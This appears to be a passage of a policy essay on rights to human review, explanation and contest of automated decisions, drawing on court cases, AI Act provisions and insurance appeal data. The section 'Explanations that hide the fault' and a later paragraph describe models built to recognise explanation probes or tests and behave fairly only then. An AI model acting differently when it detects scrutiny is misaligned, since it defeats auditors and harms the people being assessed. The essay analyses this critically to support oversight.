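The American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) described the new right as a response to worries about power, but he does not think those worries justify it. He considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and finds none sufficient: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the state's need to give each case proper consideration, and harm to third parties. Human judges are also biased and inconsistent, and nobody can look inside a judge's mind to see how they reached a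 decision. Huq would give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk go on to do what it predicts. Huq uses the term more loosely, to include fairness and privacy.

This proposal could help more people than a right to human review, which lets a reviewer correct one case at a time. One person's result cannot show that a system is badly calibrated, so anyone enforcing the proposed right would need evidence about thousands of other people's results. If a court found against the system, that evidence would give it grounds to order changes that helped everyone.

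It assumes that a better machine is available. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly selected the cases in which a judge received an algorithm's recommendation about release before trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that the risk score alone, or a large language model, would have done worse than the judge. The scoring tool was simple and language models have improved a great deal, so the result is a poor guide to how newer systems would perform.

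Even if a program were perfectly calibrated, nobody in Trelleborg's office would be deciding claims. Some scholars defend human decisions for this kind of reason, without claiming that people are more accurate. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argued in 2019 that equality requires the judge and the judged to be able, in principle, to change places. A program can't meet that requirement because it will never stand trial. A person can also explain a decision to the applicant in person, and can lose their job over it. Crootof and colleagues (2023), whom Crick discusses, point out that people in automated systems do more than correct errors. For example, they can take responsibility or slow things down. On this view, a reviewer who adds a few mistakes may still be worth having.

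But someone can be held responsible without having had a real choice. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A doctor who has 1.2 seconds for each claim can be blamed for a refusal but has hardly made the decision. Anyone who wants a human to be answerable therefore also has to care how much time that person has for each file.

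In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) identify a danger that the accuracy debate misses. They distinguish between whether a human really influences a case and whether one appears to. When a person seems to be deciding but a machine has full control, they call it "skeuomorphic humanity", after the design term for a new object that imitates an old one. They expect companies and public bodies to favour this arrangement because obvious automation puts some people off. Uber's risk team, as the Amsterdam court saw it, comes close to this arrangement.

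A caseworker's name at the bottom of each letter hides the fact that software made the decision. This harms the affected person, who cannot sensibly contest a decision without knowing who or what made it. It also harms the public, because voters can debate whether they want software to decide welfare claims only if they know that it does. A right to review that exists only on paper could therefore be worse for democratic control than open automation. Kungsbacka's social workers could object to the Trelleborg model because nobody was pretending that they would still make the decisions.

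### One file and the whole office

Review helps the affected person when they can bring new facts to someone with the power and time to act on them. A driver who can show that a suspicious journey was a genuine detour has a fair chance with such a reviewer. A job applicant whom biased software ranked too low has a worse chance, because the bias shows only across many applications and the reviewer is looking at just one. The experiments on hiring suggest that the reviewer will probably go along with the ranking.

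Review on request does much less to keep authority with people throughout an institution. The reviewer applies the same rules as the software, and somebody else chose those rules and the score that leads to a refusal. Because the office needs staff only for the people who object, its reviewers have little of the leverage that Kungsbacka's social workers had.

Reviewers may also lose the ability to judge cases. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, though, staff whose only job is to check the software will gradually get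 worse at checking it.

The prohibition in Article 22 could do more to keep people making the institution's decisions than the right to ask for a review. If courts insisted on 15 minutes of real review before each significant decision, the invented office would need its 42 people to decide claims. A deployer could still use one of the exceptions, or review just enough to satisfy a court. Regulators could make token reviews harder to pass off as real ones by asking for the figures that Uber failed to produce, including how long staff spent on each file and how often they departed from the software's decision.

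The Joint Committee on Human Rights would go further than any of this. It wants deployers to get approval before they use high-risk systems, and a regulator that can take systems off the market (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). These are system-level duties, yet the committee's chair presented the aim as letting "you, as an individual" know when AI is involved in decisions about you (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The government's deadline for a reply has passed with no commitments (Privacy International, *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*). The test for approval would be the risk of harm to human rights, so an accurate and fair benefits program might well pass even if no official could still decide a claim.

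## What can an explanation show one person?

A reviewer with fifteen minutes for a file will help an applicant more if the applicant can point to the mistake in it. To do that, the applicant has to know that software was involved and how it assessed the case. Transparency laws are meant to provide this information, but the word "transparency" covers three different things.

Notice is a statement that a deployer uses a system. It goes to everyone the system will assess, often beforehand, and may be a single sentence. An explanation gives one affected person the reasons for a decision after it is made, usually on request. System disclosure describes the whole system, including its design, error rates and results for different groups. Most of it goes to regulators, auditors and companies that buy the system, though some laws make part of it public.

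The EU's AI Act provides for notice, explanation and system disclosure. Article 26(11) requires deployers to give notice. *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists this as a right of the people affected. Article 86 grants a right to an explanation. Developers of high-risk systems must also write technical documentation for regulators and enter the systems in an EU database. Simon Vinge, the union economist, needed system disclosure from Trelleborg but had to ask for it under a law about people's own data.

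### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which people subject to automated decisions are entitled to under Article 15 of the GDPR.

According to Vienna's administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022), the data protection authority ordered the company to answer, and the company appealed. In October 2019 a federal court gave the company two weeks to provide the information or justify withholding it. The company provided nothing more. The city administration was responsible for enforcing the judgment but declined to, because it thought the company had already provided enough information.

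The company had said little except that its automated system rated her creditworthiness as especially high, which could hardly explain why the operator had turned her down. The Vienna judges thought this information was very probably false. When they referred the case to the CJEU, they therefore asked both how much an explanation must contain and whether people must be able to check that it is true. They recognised that checking a score might require data about other people scored by the same system, and suggested that a company could show such data only to a court or regulator.

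The CJEU answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could do this by showing how far different data would have changed the result. The court inferred this standard partly from the purpose of the right, since people need an explanation to use their rights under Article 22 to comment on a decision and contest it (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025).

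Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because a complex formula explains nothing to most people. But an expert appointed by the Vienna court thought nobody could verify the company's compliance without the calculation behind this woman's rating and the values it attached to each fact about her. The explanation a customer can follow may be a different document from the one an expert can check, and the CJEU's standard is mainly about the customer's.

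The court also dealt with trade secrets, which SCHUFA had invoked when it refused to tell OQ how it weighted her data. A company that considers the information secret must now give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. Customers still cannot demand the protected information directly. According to Heise's *ECJ*, SCHUFA welcomed the judgment as helping to make scoring easier to understand, which suggests it did not expect to have to reveal much.

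By then, more than five years after the federal court's order, the woman still had no further explanation and no phone contract. The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, so her case went back to the court in Vienna.

Other people benefited sooner. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the credit agencies' trade body that a general description would probably no longer be enough, that each explanation had to concern the person's own case, and that it could fine companies that failed to comply. An Austrian decision from the same year, published by the privacy campaign group noyb (2025), gave a scoring company four weeks to disclose which data about a man it had used, what statistical principles it had applied, and how each item had affected his score.

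Austria's highest administrative court has since limited who has a right to an explanation. A man requested an explanation of his credit score in 2021, two years after a mail-order company had looked it up. A lower court found in his favour because the company could use such scores to refuse customers credit. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that ruling. It held that the right to an explanation depends on a concrete automated decision that affected the person, and that the lower court had not established one. This makes notice more important, because customers who are not told about a score will find it hard to show that it counted against them.

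### Article 86 and its long delay

The European Parliament added a right to an explanation to the EU AI Act during the negotiations. This right, in *Article 86*, avoids one of these difficulties because the decision does not have to be solely automated. It applies when the deployer decided "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if an employee made the final decision. The system must be listed in the act's third annex, which covers uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 86 excludes the listed safety systems for infrastructure such as power and water.

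The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If these conditions are met, the person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Other laws can restrict this right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such an explanation. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, thinks the Dun & Bradstreet judgment could influence how courts interpret the right.

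The part of the explanation about the system's role comes unusually close to the structural concern. A refused applicant could learn whether an official weighed the case or just signed what the software produced, which is part of what the objectors in Trelleborg wanted to know about the whole office. But the deployer owes this answer only to people it has made a decision about, and each learns only about their own case. Trelleborg's program may not count as AI under the act, because it applies fixed rules that people wrote.

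Probably few people can use the right to an explanation yet, because it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the chapter that defines those systems has been postponed. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the act's general rules, which include Article 86, applying from August 2026 as planned. But a law of July 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) delayed the chapter on high-risk systems, which now applies from 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. Article 26(11), on notice, is in the same chapter and is therefore delayed too.

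If a high-risk system was on the market before that date, the act will apply to companies using it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under this wording, a bank that installs scoring software in 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never owe its customers an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR could still entitle them to one.

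### Six hundred accurate letters

Suppose that deployers gave everyone a prompt, clear and truthful explanation. A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications from an ethnic majority and 1,000 from a minority whose members rent, and therefore move, more often. Its software refuses anyone whose debts are too high for their income or who has lived at their address for less than three years.

| | Majority | Minority |
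|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused for high debts | 100 | 100 |
| Refused for less than three years at their address | 100 | 300 |
| Approved | 800 | 600 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% |

The lender writes to all 600 people it refused. A woman who moved two years ago learns that she was refused because she hadn't lived at her address long enough, and that she would have got the loan if she had lived there a year longer. She can confirm that the lender has the right date for her move. The letter meets the CJEU's standard, and a human reviewer would see that the software had applied the rule correctly.

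Yet minority applicants get loans at only three-quarters of the majority's rate. American regulators use a rule of thumb for hiring that a ratio below four-fifths suggests possible discrimination. The woman cannot see this ratio in her letter because it depends on decisions about 2,000 people. If she compared letters with the other 599 people who were refused, they would find that 400 of the 600 refusals went to minority applicants, but that could simply mean that more of them had applied. To calculate the rates, they would also need to know how many people in each group the lender approved, and approved applicants have little reason to ask for explanations. App workers who pool their access requests have a similar problem if only some of their colleagues join in.

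The difference in rates does not by itself prove that the rule is unfair. Suppose that, according to the lender's records from before the rule, 5% of recent movers failed to repay, the same as everyone else. Then the rule does not protect the lender, and it has denied loans to 400 people, 300 of them from the minority. If 15% of recent movers had failed to repay, the lender would have a business reason for the rule, and people could argue about whether that reason was good enough. Only the lender has the records needed to tell which case is true.

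The letters are still useful. Anyone who had lived at the same address for ten years could spot the error at once, and nobody is better placed to do so. The letters also show which rule caused the refusals, and the approval rates alone do not. With the letters and the lender's records, all 400 would have a case against the rule. If they won, the lender would approve 900 applicants from each group, but software would still decide every application.

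### Explanations that hide the fault

The lender's rules were simple enough to put in a letter. More complex models may combine hundreds of inputs, so companies often use separate software to estimate how much each input contributed to a particular result. Two common methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a person's record and measures how the model's answer changes.

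*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) showed that a dishonest company could exploit explanation methods that test a model on altered copies of a record. The copies tend to look unlike real records, so a model can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated when given real records, in one case by race, but used a harmless factor whenever a record looked artificial. The explanations often pointed to the harmless factor.

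An honest company's explanations can also be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, a class of explanation methods that includes SHAP may do no better than random guessing at some of the tasks people use them for, such as working out whether changing a particular input would alter the result. They found that rerunning the model with different inputs could do better. Even a perfect account of how a model reached its answer does not establish that the answer was right.

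### A right to test the decision

If rerunning a model works better than an explanation of it, people could have a right to rerun it. Stewart (2026) proposes this in *Beyond Explanation* and supports it with a survey of 168 legal disputes over automated decisions in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. Stewart recorded whether the challengers obtained evidence of how the system behaved, how good an explanation they received, and whether they won. Wins included court judgments, regulators' findings and settlements of at least $50,000.

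Among the disputes that had ended, challengers with at least some evidence won 101 out of 109. Those without any won one out of 11, although Stewart counts 13 such disputes elsewhere in the paper. In the one success, a Californian benefits agency that had locked large numbers of people out of their accounts backed down because of public and political pressure. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Challengers with evidence won 94% of the time whether they had a detailed explanation or none. Four challengers had a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

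These figures do not show that giving people evidence would make them win. Stewart acknowledges this, noting that lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove and that having a strong case may help a challenger both get evidence and win. The coding makes this problem worse because Stewart, who did it alone, counted challengers as having partial evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is close to a definition of a good case. Some classifications are also doubtful. Stewart treats six failed lawsuits against online platforms as cases with full access to the algorithm, but the courts dismissed several of them, including *Force v. Facebook*, before the claimants could demand internal documents. The finding about explanations is more interesting, but it is based on four people.

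The proposal does not depend on the statistics. A person who was refused could ask, within 30 days, to use a copy of the model that assessed them. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their application and see how the score changed, without seeing inside the model. In Stewart's example, hiring software gives a 58-year-old called Maria a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The difference would give her grounds for an appeal, in which the employer would have to justify it, but she would not win automatically.

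Stewart's proposal lets the person choose which data to vary. The CJEU suggested instead that companies show how other data would have changed a result, which leaves that choice to the company. A company is unlikely to vary a graduation year if doing so would reveal age discrimination.

Something similar has already worked once. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle claims by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its software had rejected older applicants. Stewart credits the discovery to patterns across many applicants, but the commission's complaint describes one applicant who was turned down, applied again with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical details, and got an interview. By applying twice, that applicant exposed a rule that affected more than 200 people.

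The woman refused by the invented lender would learn less from testing the software. If she changed her ethnicity on the form, the decision would stay the same, because the software does not use it. If she added a year at her address, she would get the loan, as she already knew from her letter. Testing exposes software that reacts to something it should ignore, but not a rule that treats identical applications the same way and still mostly disadvantages one group. Stewart recognises that the right would not address systemic harms, and suggests that people share their results so that regulators can look for patterns.

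Companies could also cheat by running a fairer model when they know somebody is testing, much as Slack and colleagues' models did. Stewart compares this to cheating in car emissions tests and proposes unannounced inspections by regulators. The individual right would then depend on a system-level duty to prevent cheating. The person using the right would also have to guess what might be wrong. Stewart expects that many would need help from unions, legal aid lawyers or publicly funded testers, and proposes that companies run a standard set of tests on request.

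### New York's missing notices

All of this assumes that people know software has assessed them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is a good test of whether requiring notice makes people aware. An employer that uses automated tools for hiring or promotion must tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. An independent auditor must also compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, and the employer must publish a summary of these rates, which the invented lender's applicants could not see.

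In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites for what a job-seeker would be able to find. They found audit results from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices from 13 (just over 3%).

The other employers may not have been breaking the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, so a tool generally has to outweigh every other factor or overrule the human to be covered. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. A job-seeker who finds no notice cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law, and the researchers could not tell either. As with Article 22, a deployer can avoid the duty by giving a person a large enough part in the decision, or by claiming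 to have done so.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that judged the city's enforcement ineffective. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Some people may have tried to complain and failed. When the auditors called the city's information line with test questions about these tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The agency had also checked 32 companies and found one that was not complying, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

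Smuha's "knowledge gap problem" makes complaints a particularly poor way to enforce a duty of notice. The comptroller's auditors found the possible violations by inspecting companies, without waiting for complaints. Candidates who receive the notice gain little power over the decision. The notice must tell them how to request an alternative selection process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to provide one.

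## How many wrong decisions do individual challenges correct?

A job applicant who never learns that software ranked her will not contest the ranking. Others know about the software but don't notice its mistake, or notice it and decide that a challenge isn't worth pursuing. A right to contest decisions gives none of these people a remedy, so its effect depends on how many wronged people use it.

### Naming, blaming, claiming

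Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, objected that scholars mostly studied disputes that had already reached a court or an official. They started earlier, with injuries that nobody had noticed. In their account, a person must first recognise an experience as harmful (naming), then hold somebody responsible and think a remedy is possible (blaming), and then ask that party for the remedy (claiming). A dispute begins only when the party refuses, offers less or stalls. For instance, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only after they stopped doing so.

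Most people who drop out do so early, before the responsible party hears from them. A person affected by an automated decision has to notice the decision, suspect an error, file a challenge, persist with it and win. Noticing can be harder than it was in the shipyards, where a worker might have a symptom such as shortness of breath. An applicant whom a program wrongly ranked fortieth just hears nothing. Smuha calls this the "knowledge gap problem", and Lu (2024), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, adds that unnoticed harms can build up across millions of people while escaping regulators.

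Vague reasons also make errors hard to suspect. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's draft rules, gives the example of an employer that cites only "employment information." If the employer instead said that it had recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant could check whether four was correct.

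*Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) points out that people who want to file a complaint have to find the right body and collect evidence, which takes time, money, and technical and legal knowledge. Sometimes they can't appeal at all, as when a platform removes a post and offers no way to object. Some appeals have no stated criteria for success, so a reviewer can reject a good case without explaining what would have been enough. Stewart finds that researchers and regulators have concentrated on why a system made a decision and given much less attention to these later obstacles.

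### From 5,000 errors to 120 corrections

The sequence can be reduced to a formula:

share of wrong decisions corrected = share of wronged people who know × share of those who contest × share of those who succeed

Suppose an agency's software makes 5,000 wrong decisions in a year. If 30% of the people affected notice the decision and suspect an error, 1,500 people could challenge it. If 10% of those file a challenge and persist with it, the agency faces 150 challenges. If 80% of these succeed, the agency corrects 120 decisions, or 2.4% of the total. The other 4,880 stand unless one of the challenges makes the agency change its rule for everyone.

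| Change to the example | Know | Contest | Succeed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 80% | 120 (2.4%) |
| Everyone wronged knows | 100% | 10% | 80% | 400 (8%) |
| Everyone who knows contests | 30% | 100% | 80% | 1,200 (24%) |
| Every challenge succeeds | 30% | 10% | 100% | 150 (3%) |

Raising any of the three shares would raise the number of corrections in proportion, but the success rate is already 80% and has little room to rise. Even if reviewers had all the time and authority they needed and never made a mistake, they would help only 30 more people. Much of the legal argument about human review concerns this step. Persuading more people to contest would correct far more decisions, and telling everyone about the error would more than triple the corrections even if most people still didn't contest.

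At two hours each, 150 challenges would occupy one employee for about two months a year, so this right gives the agency little reason to keep more caseworkers.

The formula also leaves out correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a hypothetical appeal process for exam grades in which mostly wealthy parents object to low marks their children deserved and reviewers give in, so total errors rise.

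### Four million denials

Some of the best real figures come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage is the private alternative that covers more than half of the people in Medicare, the public programme for older and some disabled Americans. Nearly all its members need prior authorisation, the insurer's advance approval, for some services. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024 in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. That comes to about 380,000 full or partial reversals, or 9.3% of all denials.

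Not all of these denials are automated. Insurers use AI to help review requests, but the data do not identify which denials involved software. The figures are therefore evidence of how people respond to denials, whether made by software or by an employee.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers admissions to skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after leaving hospital. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the inspector general's results for two kinds of more intensive care. The last column below is the share of denials that people appealed multiplied by the share of appeals that succeeded.

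| Denials | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

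The success rate of appeals alone is a poor guide to how many wrong denials they correct. Appeals over nursing facilities succeed more than twice as often as appeals over long-term care hospitals, but insurers reverse only a slightly higher share of nursing facility denials because people appeal them less often. Kaiser's members won half their appeals, yet fewer than one in a hundred of their denials were reversed, though Kaiser is unusual in that it generally runs its own hospitals.

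Newer figures are less useful. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives appeal success rates for 2025 of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in the private plans that run Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The 67% covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it does not show that appeals became harder to win after 2024. The rules also let insurers publish percentages without saying how many appeals they received, so an insurer that reports a success rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

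### How many of the other denials were wrong?

The 9.3% is a share of all denials, while the formula concerns only wrong ones. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones turned out to be, about 3.3 million denials in 2024 were wrong, and appeals corrected 11.5% of them. But people presumably appeal when they expect to win, so unappealed denials were probably wrong less often. If only a quarter of all denials were wrong, the same 380,000 reversals would have corrected 37% of them.

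The cost of appealing encourages people to choose strong cases. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which appealing cost roughly half the revenue that insurers had denied. A hospital that appeals to recover its money then needs a better than even chance of winning. A class action filed in 2023 alleges that an algorithm used by naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth, has an error rate above 90%, on the grounds that patients win more than 90% of their appeals. That win rate cannot establish the algorithm's error rate, because patients choose which denials to appeal. UnitedHealth says that the tool does not make coverage decisions.

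Felstiner and colleagues noted that researchers cannot find people who are unaware of an injury by asking them about it, because the question may alert them. They suggested using data about the whole group instead, for example by comparing how many people a dose of radiation should have made ill with how many know they are ill. The equivalent for denials is to have experts re-examine a sample of them, whether or not anyone appealed.

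The inspector general reviewed denials from June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019 people appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than eight in ten of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 6% of all denials. If each reversal corrected a wrong denial, appeals fixed almost half of the wrong ones. That is much better than 2.4%, and quoting only the small share of denials that people appeal leaves it out. But almost half is the most that appeals could have fixed, because KFF notes that a reversal may only mean that the original request lacked a document, in which case the insurer had not necessarily made a mistake.

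Health insurance is also a favourable setting for individual challenges. The patient receives a refusal, and a doctor who has already judged the treatment necessary can file the appeal. The sums are large, since a stay in a skilled nursing facility costs traditional Medicare $16,000 on average. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, so the patient need not persist. Job applicants have none of these advantages, which may partly explain why New York received only two complaints about hiring software in about two years.

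Counts of complaints under Article 22 of the GDPR are scarce. The nearest figures for a data protection right concern the "right to be forgotten", which lets people in Europe ask search engines to remove certain results about them. Google has received about 500,000 requests a year, or one for every 900 people in the EU, and granted roughly half (Solove, 2023, *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*). These figures don't show what share of people with a good claim made one, but the right is easy to use compared with other data protection rights, because people can find the offending result by searching for their own name and they know which company to ask.

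### Who drops out

Felstiner and colleagues expected a person's social position to affect every step, including whether they recognize an injury. A note in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* cites research in which better-off consumers were more dissatisfied with what they bought. Their goods were no worse, so the likely explanation was that they expected more.

Reforms that make it easier to contest decisions can widen the gap between better-off and poorer people. Suppose that the agency's 5,000 errors fall equally on the two groups. Among the better-off, half know of the error and 20% of those contest it. Among the poorer, 20% know and 5% of those contest. With the same 80% success rate, the agency corrects 200 decisions for the better-off and 20 for the poorer. If it then abolishes a filing fee and the share who contest doubles in both groups, the numbers become 400 and 40,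 and the gap between them doubles. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that much of the effort to widen access to justice had this effect, because it helped people who already knew they had a claim.

Telling everyone about the error but keeping the fee would produce 400 corrections for better-off people and 100 for poorer people. The better-off group's advantage would fall from 10-to-1 to 4-to-1.

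There is little data on who appeals. Medicare Advantage insurers report appeals as totals for each government contract, without the income or education of the people who appealed. There is better data on who is denied. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (2024) found that insurers denied 2.11% of preventive care claims from households earning under $30,000 a year and 1.02% from those earning $100,000 or more. Patients with a high school education or less had 1.79% of their claims denied, compared with 1.14% for college graduates, and much of that gap came from billing errors. If people on low incomes also appeal less often, they are disadvantaged at both stages, but these figures cannot confirm that they do.

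The inspector general also found that insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. These residents would often struggle to challenge an insurer without help.

### When reversals are cheaper than repairs

A deployer that receives few challenges can afford to lose them. Suppose that each of the 5,000 wrong decisions refuses somebody $1,000, that handling a challenge costs the deployer $300, and that repairing the software would cost $500,000. If the deployer leaves the fault alone, it spends $45,000 on handling 150 challenges and pays $120,000 to the people who win. If it repairs the software, it spends $500,000 and also owes $5 million to people it would otherwise have refused, so leaving the fault alone would cost less even if the repair were free.

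Fixing the fault would be worthwhile for the deployer only if each successful challenge cost it about $46,000, but the challenger is owed only $1,000. Few legislatures would set damages that high. They could instead raise the number of successful challenges, or fine the deployer for the fault without waiting for a complaint.

Some deployers have better reasons to fix mistakes. A lender that wrongly refuses reliable borrowers loses the interest they would have paid, and an employer that rejects good applicants ends up with weaker staff. These deployers would gain from fixing the fault, but they may not know about it, because rejected borrowers and applicants go elsewhere and leave little evidence of the mistake. Deployers have the strongest incentive to leave a fault in place where refusals save them money, as in insurance and public benefits.

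KFF's July 2026 analysis raises the possibility that insurers make a version of this calculation for nursing facilities. An insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to concede those it gets, because any it doesn't concede go to the independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's published quality rating. This would explain the 95% success rate without assuming that 95% of the denials were mistakes. The 2023 class action alleges that UnitedHealth kept using the naviHealth tool because it knew that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal, though a lawsuit's allegation is weak evidence of a company's motives.

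There is better evidence that outside review affects how insurers treat the people who do appeal. Medicaid and marketplace plans, whose members won fewer appeals in 2025, do not have to send the denials they uphold to an independent reviewer. KFF reports that the inspector general has suggested this may help explain the difference, although the three markets also cover different people and services. The automatic review is a duty on the insurer that seems to strengthen an individual right. But if insurers concede early to avoid it, the independent reviewer never sees the cases that would look worst.

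Winning a challenge does not undo all the harm either. In the three kinds of care the inspector general studied, the initial denial delayed treatment by an average of five to six days.

Compensation has replaced demands for structural change before. According to the same article on disputes, American workers in the early twentieth century wanted radical improvements in industrial safety, but settled for a system of payments to the injured because employers would not give way. Such payments can still encourage safety if most injured workers receive them, since each accident then costs the employer money, but they encourage it much less if only 2.4% of the injured are paid.

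### Respect, errors and chores

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, as a supplement to audits and impact assessments. They base this right on due process. On this view, giving the affected person a hearing acknowledges that their account of the facts matters, and it also exposes mistakes.

They stress that rights to contest can differ greatly in design. A law can set precise rules or a general standard, and it can provide only a procedure or also state what a challenger is entitled to. One of their examples is the American law on credit card bills. A cardholder who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days can withhold that amount while the bank investigates, and the bank has to resolve the dispute within 90 days. This design helps the cardholder at almost every step of the sequence. The monthly statement lists every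 charge, she knows what she bought, and delay does her little harm because she keeps the money in the meantime. Low rates of challenge elsewhere may therefore reflect badly designed rights.

Solove is much less hopeful and describes data protection rights as chores. Exercising them once might be worthwhile, but hundreds or thousands of organisations hold data about each person and keep adding to it, so nobody could check them all. People who do not exercise their rights risk being told they do not care about privacy. Solove also argues that correcting a record does not change the method used to judge people. Americans can correct their credit reports but have no say over the formula that turns a report into a score.

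The insurance figures only partly support the first of these objections. In 2024, people appealed only slightly more than one in ten denials, even though their doctors could file for them. But the inspector general's check of the 2019 denials does not rule out that appeals reached a large share of the wrong ones. The burden Solove describes is probably heaviest for people who deal with many deployers and have no professional to help them.

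The appeal figures support Solove's doubt that individual corrections change a deployer's practice. If insurers had learned from the appeals they lost, they should have repeated fewer mistakes, and later appeals should have succeeded less often. Yet more than eight in ten appeals succeeded in every year from 2019 to 2024, while the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%. Missing documents could also explain this pattern, because insurers would keep denying incomplete requests and reversing the denials once the papers arrived. Some insurers did cut back on prior authorisation during this period, including UnitedHealth, which required it for fewer services and exempted some doctors with good records. But KFF links the changes across the industry to closer attention from regulators.

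The inspector general's findings also support Kaminski and Urban's claim that challenges expose errors. The inspector general treated the 95% success rate as a sign that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and recommended that Medicare's administrators address the problems in the first reviews. The government thus learned where to look from a fairly small number of appeals, though it could see the pattern only because it had collected data from many insurers. Medicare's administrators neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation outright, but in 2026 they began a pilot to collect figures for each type of service.

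Appeals are still a crude way to detect errors, because they come from people who knew about the decision and thought they could win. A random check of 400 decisions would include cases where the person never suspected anything. If 10% of decisions were wrong, the check would estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. But it would not give these people a chance to be heard, so it cannot replace what Kaminski and Urban value in a hearing. It might also miss a fact that only the affected person knows.

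Solove would keep individual rights in a supporting role and put more of the work on organisations. American credit law already does this in places. Credit agencies generally may not report a bankruptcy more than ten years old, even if the borrower never asks them to leave it out. But someone whose report includes one anyway will still need a way to complain.

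## When do individual cases change the whole system?

The 120 people who won corrections from the hypothetical agency did not help the other 4,880 unless one of their challenges also made the agency change its rule. Individual cases can lead to wider change through four main channels: binding precedent, representative actions, regulators who act on pooled complaints, and pooled access to data.

### From one case to many

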